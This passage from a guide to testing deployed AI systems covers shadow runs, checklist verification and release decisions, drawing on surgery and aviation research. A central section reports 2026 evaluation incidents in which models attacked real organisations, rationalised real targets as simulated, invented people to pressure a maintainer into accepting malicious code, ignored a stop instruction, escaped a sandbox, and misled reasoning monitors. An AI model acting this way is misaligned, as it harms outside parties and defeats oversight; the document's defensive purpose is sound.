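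Shadow runs cannot show whether nurses will start ignoring alarms after many false ones, or how staff will treat a patient whose image the system has rejected. If a system acts on its surroundings, as a self-driving car does, the recording stops being a valid test once the system makes a different decision from the one recorded, because that decision would have changed what happened next. Testing these things requires a period of supervised use after the shadow run.

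A shadow run should last long enough to collect the cases needed and cover conditions that recur at the site, such as night shifts, weekends and winter. A July run in Austin, for example, would have encountered few school buses because schools are closed. Rare events need a separate test, because even a full year may not include a power cut across a third of the city. An operator can simulate the load from such an outage by sending its remote staff a sudden burst of requests.

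D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluation, another way to test a particular difference between sites. Testers change one feature of an input and check whether the output changes when it shouldn't. A clinic with poor lighting could darken 200 stored photographs by different amounts and see when the readings change or the system starts rejecting images. This requires no new patients, although darkening a file only approximates poor lighting.

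### Sites with few cases or staff

Many sites cannot do all this. A hospital with 200 visits a month would need about 14 months to collect 93 sepsis cases, and someone would have to extract the records and decide which patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without any validation of their own. If the rules required a full local study, small hospitals might go without a useful system, or use it and fill in the form without doing the study.

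Pooling results across sites can help. The four health systems in the sepsis study each ran the same analysis on their own records and combined only the results, so no patient data left any of them. A group of small hospitals could do the same with one shared analyst. However, a pooled figure can hide poor performance at one site. Emory's results, for example, combine six hospitals and do not show whether one of them did much worse than the others.

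A small sample can also expose a serious failure, even if it can't confirm good performance. Suppose a hospital sees 15 sepsis cases during a shadow run and expects the model to catch 60 percent of them. If the model catches nine, its true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 80 percent. But if it catches four or fewer, the hospital has good reason to stop, because a result that low would occur only about once in a hundred runs if the true rate were 60 percent. The hospital should set this limit before the run starts.

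The remaining option is to have a person check every case until enough have accumulated, as the retina specialists did in Thailand. This protects patients while the evidence is limited, and each check adds a labelled case to the validation. It is harder for the clinics with the fewest specialists, which often have the most to gain from automated screening. They may need to send images to a regional hospital for checking, over the same internet connection that the system uses.

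## Checking that the environment is what the checklist says it is

Comparing a planned configuration with a tested one only works if the team knows which configuration it is running. A line such as "network access: none" may be stated (copied from a design document, a supplier's email or a prompt) or measured (somebody tried to open an outside connection from the machine and failed). It can be hard to tell which on a completed form.

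In the housing association's March record, the line for network access is a measurement, because a tester tried to connect and failed. The line for the content filter is just "off", which repeats a setting. A measurement requires an action that would have turned out differently if the line were false. Reading "internet: disabled" on a settings page doesn't quite qualify, because the page shows what somebody asked for and not what the network does.

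In the summer of 2026, several AI developers learned that a stated line about their own safety tests had been wrong.

### The incidents at Irregular

The company Irregular tests unreleased models for AI developers, partly by giving them simulated computer networks to attack. In one kind of test, called capture the flag, the model has to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of this kind in which Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, although the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and says neither company knew about the open connection until July.

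Anthropic started looking for incidents after OpenAI disclosed one with a different cause. In OpenAI's incident, models escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the access.

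The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The last column comes from a longer assessment Anthropic published in September, for which it reran the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw.

| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real | What the reruns added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real, and continued in all four runs | It continued much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
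| Mythos 5 (one run) | 15 real systems that ran its malicious software, and then more of one security company's infrastructure | Wrote that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided it was in a simulation | Stronger clues made little difference, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Internal research model (one run) | One company's internet-facing application | Treated the target as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that it was real and stopped | It continued in most of the reruns |

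In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had mostly described the real systems as simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest model had decided to stop. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind on both points. It concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly, and that the newest model's decision to stop may have been luck.

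The September assessment also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

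Other developers had similar trouble. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular. That model, too, had been told it had no internet access. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists an incident with Meta's Muse Spark model among those that exposed weak test environments and access controls.

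Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the case that involved several of its customers. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for the models to attack. They normally checked such names against real ones, but they missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions gave the model both the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. In fewer than one in 10,000 runs, a model went outside the simulation, usually after hundreds of turns.

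Parts of this account don't fit well with Anthropic's. Irregular traces all the public disclosures to an issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each happened in a different scenario. Irregular may mean the open connection, which all three had in common. Irregular also says the shared case shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly protected. That is reasonable as a comment on the models' skill, but Opus 4.7 attacked the company even after identifying it as real, which Anthropic considers reckless.

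### Searching for a rare failure

Reading a sample of transcripts may not be enough to find out whether an environment is as described. Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The trouble is that a sample rarely includes a rare event. If $k$ of $N$ runs went wrong and a team reads $n$ of them at random, the chance of reading at least one bad run is about

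$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^k$$

With $N = 141{,}006$, $k = 6$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 4 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the team would need to read

$$n \approx 141{,}006 \times \left(1 - 0.05^{1/6}\right) \approx 55{,}400$$

transcripts, or 39 percent of the total. Even then, it would probably not find everything. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, and each of the other two incidents occurred in only one run. The chance that a sample of 55,400 would include all three incidents is only about 13 percent.

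The calculation also assumes that a reader recognises a bad run, which is hard in this kind of test. Irregular points out that the logs of a simulated cyberattack are full of suspicious activity by design, so existing monitoring tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents were also long, lasting between about 10 and 34 hours each.

A targeted search works better if the failure leaves a recognisable trace. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. But it covers only the transcripts that somebody thought to include, which was the weak point in July.

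Trying to open an outside connection before the first run would have taken a few seconds. Anthropic says that carefully validating every route to the internet would have helped expose the problem sooner.

### The UK institute's incident

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, disclosed an incident in which it had deliberately given the models internet access, to test them with the tools a human attacker would have, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Measuring the connection would not have prevented the incident, because a checklist that recorded both facts would have been correct.

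UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The institute counted 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These rates are hard to generalise from because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute has found no resulting harm.

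Misbehaviour this frequent is easy to find by sampling. A random sample of 30 of the 122 transcripts would have had about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 10 runs with misbehaviour. But the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

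UK AISI says it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts also contained an error that led the agent to conclude it could not solve the task within the intended limits. The error cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

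The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before it resumed them. It announced on 1 October, in UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work:

- It tightened its controls on internet access. Under the plan in the incident report, staff have to justify giving a model access each time, where previously it was the default for these tests.
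- It introduced monitoring during each run. The report specified a monitor that could flag or block an action outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. The report promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.

It has also been reviewing old tests, and had scanned about 40,000 earlier transcripts when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

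A checklist should give the reason for each permission as well as its current state. If an entry reads "Internet access: on, because the agent has to download tools", a reviewer can question that reason when the team switches to a more capable model, for instance by asking whether the team could download the tools in advance.

### What the model takes its surroundings to be

A model may act differently on two identical machines if it treats one of them as a test. Anything that leads it to do so, such as a sentence in the prompt, an invented company name or records that look made up, is part of the configuration. This includes the false line in Anthropic's prompts, because a model told that it has no internet access can reasonably infer that any website it reaches is a copy.

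Mythos 5 also relied on evidence that did not support its conclusion. According to Anthropic, it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. It also failed to recognise the genuine organisations that vouch for secure websites. In the UK test, iTnews reports, the model reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real but still treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

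The effect on test results can go in either direction. Let $q$ be the share of runs in which the model treats its surroundings as a test, $h_T$ its rate of harmful actions in those runs, and $h_R$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$h = q\,h_T + (1-q)\,h_R$$

Suppose two models each classify 90 percent of runs as tests before release, but only 5 percent afterwards. When a model classifies a run as a test, model A is careless because it treats nothing in the run as real, while model B is careful because it treats the run as monitored.

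| | $h_T$ | $h_R$ | Harmful runs before release | Harmful runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 2% | 27.2% | 3.4% |
| Model B | 2% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.6% |

A buyer who relied on the test alone would choose model B, which does nearly three times as much harm in use.

This uncertainty affects how to interpret the newer models' better results. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident at Irregular, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Kumari, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays of the UK incident, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether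 newer models did better because of better training or because they noticed they were in a test. If they noticed the test, some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

What a model writes about its surroundings is also a stated item, so reading its reasoning doesn't settle whether the environment is what the checklist says it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, ran simulated versions of the UK test. Mythos 5 often claimed, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

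Written reasoning can mislead monitors as well. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident at Irregular because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor can also compare the network log with a list of permitted addresses, neither of which the model's reasoning can alter.

A team can measure the effect of these cues by varying them and checking whether the model's actions change, as Anthropic did in its reruns. The housing association could send 500 requests from tenants with names like "Test Tenant 12", then repeat them with ordinary invented names and addresses. If the assistant looks up the wrong tenancy or makes forbidden calls more often in one set, the March results depended on how the test data looked. Both runs should use a sealed copy of the database. UK AISI's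 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### Checks that can fail

In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. It advises them to limit an agent's permissions, use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly, and test their emergency shutdown procedures. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. The guidance does not cover systems already in production, but much of it is useful for any checklist that describes an environment.

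The table gives the housing association actions that can fail, because advice like this is easy to turn into questions that a team can answer without testing anything. A team can truthfully answer yes to "Is there a shutdown procedure?" even if the procedure doesn't work. The checks on permissions and shutdown follow the Australian guidance, and those on connections, names and solvable tasks draw on what Anthropic and Irregular learned.

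| Line on the checklist | What the team does | The check fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can reach only the booking site | Tries to reach an outside server that the association owns, then the booking site | The outside server records a visit, or the booking site does not answer |
| Every company in the test data is fictional | Looks up each name and web address on the day of the test | Anyone outside the association owns one |
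| The assistant cannot alter tenancy records | Tries to change a dummy record from the assistant's own account | The record changes |
| The content filter is on | Sends a stored message that the filter should block | The assistant answers it |
| The assistant can complete each test task | Has a member of staff complete it with the same tools and permissions | The member of staff cannot |
| Staff can stop the assistant | Has the person on duty stop a live test without advance warning | It takes more than five minutes, or a booking appears afterwards |

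The team has to attempt the outside connection from inside the assistant's environment, with the same account and tools, because a test from a laptop on the office network doesn't show what the assistant can reach. The team also has to try the booking site, because a machine that is offline would pass the first half of the check. Each machine needs its own test. If one machine in 20 has an open connection, testing a single machine picked at random will miss the fault 95 percent of the time. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

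A failed connection attempt is weaker evidence that an environment is isolated when the model is good at finding ways around obstacles. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI removed many of the connections from its training and test environments but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents the company set to look for weaknesses found some in almost every remaining service. An ordinary attempt to open a web page might have failed in the same environments. Before tests of hacking ability, Anthropic therefore wants partners to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. For an assistant that answers repair requests, a connection test and a strict list of permitted addresses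 are probably enough.

Names need checking repeatedly because new websites appear all the time, as Irregular now recognises. The housing association has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its test data includes an invented "Northgate Plumbing" and a real firm has that name, a stray test booking could send a plumber to an empty flat. Web addresses ending in .test avoid this because internet standards reserve that ending and nobody can register one. However, the model can tell from such an address that it is in a test. When realism matters, the association can register an ordinary-looking address itself, so that any stray message reaches its own server.

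The prompt should also state the limits, in a form that still holds if the environment is misconfigured. Anthropic recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a statement that the model has no access. If the connection turns out to be open, the statement is false and gives the model reason to think that whatever it finds is simulated, while the instruction still applies. A model may still disobey the instruction. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form after being told to stop before submitting it. Anthropic responded to this and similar cases by restricting live internet access across its internal evaluations.

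A shutdown rehearsal should test the alarm first, because noticing a problem can take longer than stopping it. In the UK incident, staff needed an hour to stop the runs, but the activity had gone on for about three days before anyone knew. At 2,000 requests a month, the housing association's assistant would handle about 12 requests in an hour and nearly 300 in three working days. The team could have a colleague make a forbidden booking from the assistant's account and time how long somebody takes to react. After the shutdown, the team should check whether the assistant's credentials still work and whether any bookings are still queued. It should also test whether the assistant can end a task by itself, which the early version of Opus 4.6 could not do.

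## How habit makes a completed checklist misleading

A shutdown rehearsal is informative the first time a team runs it. By the twentieth release, the person on duty may know when to expect it, and whoever fills in the form may write "passed" before the test has finished. A checklist only helps if people keep doing the checks. The evidence that checklists help is mixed even in surgery, where researchers have followed many thousands of patients.

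### Surgical checklists

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item World Health Organization list at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. The surgical team confirms items such as the patient's identity and the sponge count aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards.

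| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patients with a major complication | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Patients for whom staff took all six measured safety steps | 34.2% | 56.7% |

Haynes and colleagues did not assign the checklist to operating rooms at random, because they expected its use in one room to affect the others. Anything else that changed at the same time could therefore have contributed to the improvement. Each hospital learned where its existing practice was weak, and its staff received training. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but teams could know about the study without being watched.

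Results from individual hospitals suggest more than one cause. At one hospital, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent, which accounts for more than a third of the overall improvement. The share of its patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 29.8 to 96.2 percent, and surgical-site infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The checklist could plausibly have caused these changes. At another hospital, staff took all six steps for 94.1 percent of patients before the checklist and 94.2 percent afterwards, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better compliance with the six steps can't explain that drop. The new team briefings might, but the researchers could not measure how often they took place.

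A much larger study found almost no effect. In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before the change with 106,370 afterwards. The risk of death fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the risk of complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

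The two studies' findings on deaths are closer than they seem. The Ontario data are consistent with anything from a 20 percent cut in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, so they rule out an effect as large as the near-halving in the earlier study, but not a smaller one. In that earlier study, the death rate at the four hospitals in high-income countries fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could also have been chance.

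The complication results are harder to reconcile, because the rate at the same four hospitals fell from 10.3 to 7.1 percent. Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, which are less reliable than the data gathered by trained collectors in the earlier study. Also, about 61 percent of the Ontario operations were day cases, compared with roughly 10 percent in the earlier study. But readmissions and emergency visits did not fall in Ontario either, and those are easier to count. Longwoods published an objection to the Ontario study's methods from a group that included someone who had helped hospitals across Canada introduce the checklist.

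Another explanation is that Ontario's staff completed the form without doing all the checks. The hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 percent of operations from mid-2010. Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted such figures in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death there fell only for patients with a complete checklist. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, since staff may skip items in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to die.

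Training may also matter. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. According to Urbach and colleagues, the other studies that found a large benefit combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks.

Selective publication could also make checklists look better than they are. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist and three had significantly more. If each hospital had studied only itself, those six could each have published a success.

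### Checklists for a crisis

The surgical checklist is meant for every operation, whereas Arriaga, Bader and Wong (2013), in *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, tested lists for emergencies such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. Seventeen teams worked through 106 scenarios in a simulated operating room, each using the lists in a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and working from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with the lists and 23 percent without them, and every team did better with them.

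Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence of cause and effect than either hospital study. However, the trial measured completed steps, not patient survival. Medical Xpress' *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) also reports the researchers' caution that teams might not follow the lists as well in a real operating room. The trial provided lists for the crises it simulated, so it gives no evidence about crises that have no list.

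*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) distinguishes the normal checklist, which pilots use on every flight, from the abnormal checklist, which they use for emergencies and malfunctions. Pilots rarely need the abnormal checklist and know how much depends on it, but Degani and Wiener say that pilots do not always recognize how much depends on the normal one. A release checklist is like a normal checklist because it is used routinely. After a configuration change, it needs the attention that pilots give to an abnormal checklist, but it looks the same as it did before the change.

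### Familiar methods and habitual slips

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments on people who kept using a familiar method when a simpler one would do. The task was to measure out an amount of water with three jars. Suppose the jars hold 18, 90 and 4 units and the target is 64. One solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 18-unit jar once and the 4-unit jar twice:

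$$90 - 18 - 2 \times 4 = 64$$

After several problems that called for this method, participants got one that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 14, 40 and 4 units and a target of 18, the old method works ($40 - 14 - 2 \times 4 = 18$), but so does filling the two smaller jars ($14 + 4 = 18$). People who had practised the long method tended to keep using it. When Luchins told them "Don't be blind", more than half found the shorter solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The warning helped, but many people still missed the shorter solution.

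Luchins had the impression that more practice made no difference to people's flexibility. Crooks and McNeil tested this by giving people between 0 and 40 practice problems, and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. If the same is true of checklists, the most experienced person on a team may be the least likely to notice that a familiar check no longer fits.

The habit is also hard to prevent. In a 1950 paper excerpted by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and a co-author described most earlier attempts as ineffective. They then tried using real jars and liquid, with little success. *Einstellung defused*, a later study with real jars at a sink, had more encouraging results.

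In these puzzles from Luchins's water jar experiments, the old method still gives the right answer, so the habit only wastes effort. On a release checklist, the old test can give a pass that no longer means what it used to. Luchins's participants could also see the size of every jar, while a release team may not know that anything has changed.

The psychologist James Reason described a different kind of error, in which someone intends one action but carries out a more practised one, usually while thinking about something else. For instance, a driver who means to stop at a shop drives straight home instead. Someone testing the housing association's assistant could know that it has moved to a new machine and still type the old address. A warning to be careful is unlikely to help much, because the tester already knows about the move. Having the test script read the address from the configuration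 record would work better.

### How pilots run a checklist from memory

For *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener sat in the cockpit with 42 crews at one US airline, on 72 flights, to see how pilots use checklists in practice. They did not tell the crews why they were there, and they took no notes during the flights. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and searched databases of accidents and incidents. They described what they saw but did not try to estimate how common each problem was.

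Most airlines use a method called challenge and response. The pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One then reads each checklist item aloud, and the other looks at the control and answers. This should catch errors because the list backs up the pilots' memory and each pilot checks the other.

In practice, crews sometimes lost both protections. At night, some took out the card without turning on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in its slot. Some pilots gave the right answer as soon as they heard the item, without looking at the control, while the pilot reading the list kept looking at the card. Some read out several items together and got several answers back. When a list was long, crews tended to set the controls as they read, which left nothing to check their work against.

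Even pilots who look at the control can misread it. Many of the pilots interviewed said they had at some time looked at an item in the wrong position, seen it as correct and answered accordingly.

Habit may have made a completed checklist misleading on Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, which crashed just after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. Yet the cockpit recorder picked up the correct exchange, with one officer calling "flaps" and another replying "fifteen, fifteen, green light" less than a second later. Investigators thought this left little time to do what the answer required. An automatic alarm should have warned the crew about the flaps, but a component had failed.

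The recording is useful evidence about checklists because the crew gave the right reply at the right point, with specific values. Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer with the value they see instead of "set" or "checked", which are easier to say without looking. But the Delta crew's values were the same on many flights, so a pilot could give them from memory. Degani and Wiener also recommend touching or pointing at each control, which is harder to do without looking.

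### Two opposite errors

An organisation that learns about such shortcuts may tell its staff to follow the procedure more strictly. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, argues that this can increase a different kind of error, in which people keep to a procedure that no longer fits the situation. People can also make things worse by departing from the procedure.

His main example is an airliner that crashed near Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1998, killing all 229 people on board. The crew smelled burning, then reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early so the aircraft would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on working through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire spread until the crew could no longer control the aircraft.

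The case for abandoning the checklist is less clear than it looks. Dekker points out that the crew did not know how bad the fire was or whether a faster landing would work. If they had skipped the checklists and crashed while landing too heavy, people might have blamed them for that instead.

Dekker says that pressure to comply makes people demand more evidence before they depart from a procedure. Invented figures for 100 configuration changes, 10 of which make the usual checklist inadequate, show the trade-off:

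| Instruction to staff | Inadequate checklists followed anyway (of 10) | Adequate checklists wrongly departed from (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the form | 7 | 1 |
| Use your judgment | 2 | 20 |
| Use your judgment, with a record of what has changed | 2 | 4 |

Making the rule stricter or looser only exchanges one error for the other. Staff need better information or more skill to reduce both. Dekker recommends that organisations find out why practice differs from the written procedure and train people to judge when to adapt it. He admits that how to teach this is an open question.

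The housing association could follow an inadequate checklist by running the March tests on the new assistant, even though none of them involves booking a contractor. It could also wrongly depart from the checklist by skipping the refusal tests because "only the machine has changed", when the number format has changed too.

Dekker also explains how deviations become normal. Staff skip a step because the rule was written for the worst case, and nothing bad happens. The shorter version becomes the new standard, and the next deviation from it is also small. Degani and Wiener quote a report from a crew that took off from Denver without the fuel for the flight and noticed about ten minutes later. The crew had left the fuel item open and continued with the checklist. According to the report, the fuel was not on board by the end of the checklist on about 75 percent of the airline's flights from Denver.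 An open fuel item was therefore normally no reason for concern.

A signature can also mean different things to different people. Dekker describes research on aircraft maintenance in which supervisors took a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic had followed the procedure. To the mechanics, it meant they had got the job done despite missing tools or too little time. Anyone reading a completed release checklist should ask the people who filled it in what a tick means to them, preferably before anything goes wrong.

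### Six ways a completed checklist can mislead

These studies observed surgical teams, pilots, mechanics and people solving puzzles, so applying them to teams that release AI systems is an inference. Release teams also repeat the same form, often close to a deadline and usually without incident. But they have hours or days where a flight crew has seconds, and they can automate many checks instead of relying on memory. The survey of Google teams by Breck and colleagues did study such teams, but it covered which tests they had implemented, not how carefully people carried them out. The AI cases below come mostly from companies' own accounts of single incidents. They are evidence that each failure can happen, but not of how often it does or whether habit caused it.

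#### Someone accepts an item on another person's word

Anthropic and Irregular both relied on a statement that the test machines had no internet access. The visible sign on a form is an answer such as "confirmed" or "no change", with no value, time or name. The remedy is to ask for an answer that nobody can give without looking:

| Item | Answer possible from memory | Answer that requires a check |
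|---|---|---|
| Model build | Same as last time | The loaded file's hash begins 7c2e |
| Temperature | Checked | 0, in a request logged today at 10.42 |
| Network access | Booking site only | Our outside server recorded no visit at 10.50; the booking site answered |
| Content filter | On | Blocked today's test message at 10.55 |
| Human review | In place | Staff read all 60 of yesterday's drafts and changed four |

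Staff can still copy a value from the previous form, much as the Delta crew could recite the flap setting without checking it. To prevent this, the team can have a second person choose a new test message each time or have a script fill in the value. The script needs checking too, because it could fail unnoticed, as the alarm on Flight 1141 did.

#### The test cannot detect the new fault

In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed faults in the systems serving Claude, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. A test that misses faults is hard to spot because its results look good. One sign is that every version has passed it for months and nobody can name a fault it would catch.

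The value of a pass depends on how often the test would also pass with the fault present. Let $p$ be the chance of a fault before the test, $m$ the chance that the test passes despite the fault, and $c$ the chance that it passes when there is no fault. After a pass, the chance of a fault is

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)\,c}$$

Suppose a new configuration has a 10 percent chance of a fault, and a sound system passes the test 99 percent of the time. A pass lowers the chance of a fault to 2.2 percent if faulty systems pass 20 percent of the time, but only to 9.6 percent if they pass 95 percent of the time. The completed checklist shows the same pass in both cases, so readers can't tell from it how likely a fault still is.

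The remedy is to introduce the fault on purpose in a test copy. Before relying on its tool-call test, the housing association could remove the marker that opens the assistant's turn, as happened by accident in vLLM, and see whether the test fails. If the test still passes, the team should replace it or stop counting it as evidence about that fault.

#### Testers use a different build

When Anthropic investigated the memory bug in Claude Code, an experiment that ran only on its internal servers made the bug harder to reproduce. A test report with no build number, or a different one from the release, is a sign that the tested configuration may differ from the one customers use. Repeated customer complaints that staff cannot reproduce are another. The test script should read the build number and the list of active experiments from the running product, and reject the results if either differs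 from what customers have. At least one tester should also work from an ordinary customer account, because staff accounts may have settings that nobody listed.

#### Someone removes a protection because its reason seems to have gone

In August 2025, Anthropic removed a workaround after rewriting the code that had made it necessary. The removal exposed a second fault that the workaround had been hiding. Reviewers should look for changes described as clean-ups that delete a filter, a limit or a workaround. The team should install the new code first, leave the old protection on, and log every time the protection alters a result. If it still alters results, something other than the original problem is triggering it, and the team should find the cause before removing the protection.

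Keeping everything forever isn't safe either, as the unneeded alignment function on Ariane 5 showed. Each protection should therefore have a note on why it exists and which test would fail without it, so a later team can decide whether to keep it without guessing.

#### People read a warning as normal variation

In early March 2026, Anthropic could not at first distinguish complaints about Claude Code from the usual variation in feedback. The warning sign in such cases is a series of complaints that staff close one at a time, each with its own explanation, even though many of them began after the same release.

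A team can decide in advance how many complaints should prompt an investigation. If the housing association normally gets 10 complaints a week about the assistant, and they arrive independently, it would get 18 or more by chance in about one week in 70, so a limit of 18 would cause less than one false alarm a year on average. But if a fault raised the average to 13, the count would reach 18 in only about one week in nine, and the team might not notice for two months. The team should also sort complaints by type and by the version each tenant used, since a small overall rise may be a large one within a single group. Staff should be able to start an investigation below the limit if a single complaint is serious.

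#### The checklist has no item for the new risk

At Dhahran, nobody had set a limit on how long a Patriot battery could run before a restart. A form doesn't show which checks are missing, so the reader has to compare it with the configuration record. Each difference between the tested and planned configurations should have at least one check that would fail if the difference mattered. If the assistant has a new booking tool but the form hasn't changed since March, an item is probably missing.

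The form can prompt this comparison by starting with an open question: what is different this time, and which check covers it? Someone who did not write the form should answer first, because its author is most used to its items. After a few releases, people may start writing "nothing" out of habit here too. The team can test for this by occasionally changing a setting in a practice release and seeing whether anyone reports it.

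Adding an item after every incident eventually makes the checklist too long to use well. Degani and Wiener found that some older aircraft had as many as 76 items to check before engine start, and many pilots complained of accidentally skipping items on long lists. They recommend splitting long lists into shorter ones and putting the most critical items near the beginning, before an interruption becomes likely. For the June release, the housing association could put the number format, the booking tool, the new permissions and the longer run at the top, and have a script check the items that haven't changed.

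## Deciding on release, releasing in stages and stopping

The housing association now has a completed form for June, and somebody has to decide whether to release the assistant, hold it back or try it with a few tenants first. The association should agree the terms of that decision before the results arrive, as its board did for the change of number format.

### What to write down in advance

Whoever decides on the release needs a comparison of the tested configuration with the one to be released, the test results with the number of cases behind each, a list of differences that no test covers, and a way to roll the release back if it fails. If any of these is missing, the release should wait.

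The association can also fix the consequence of each result while nobody knows what the results will be. For example:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The assistant reaches an outside server | No release, and no manager can waive this |
| The confidence interval for the change in wrong tenancies lies within one point | The release goes ahead to its first stage |
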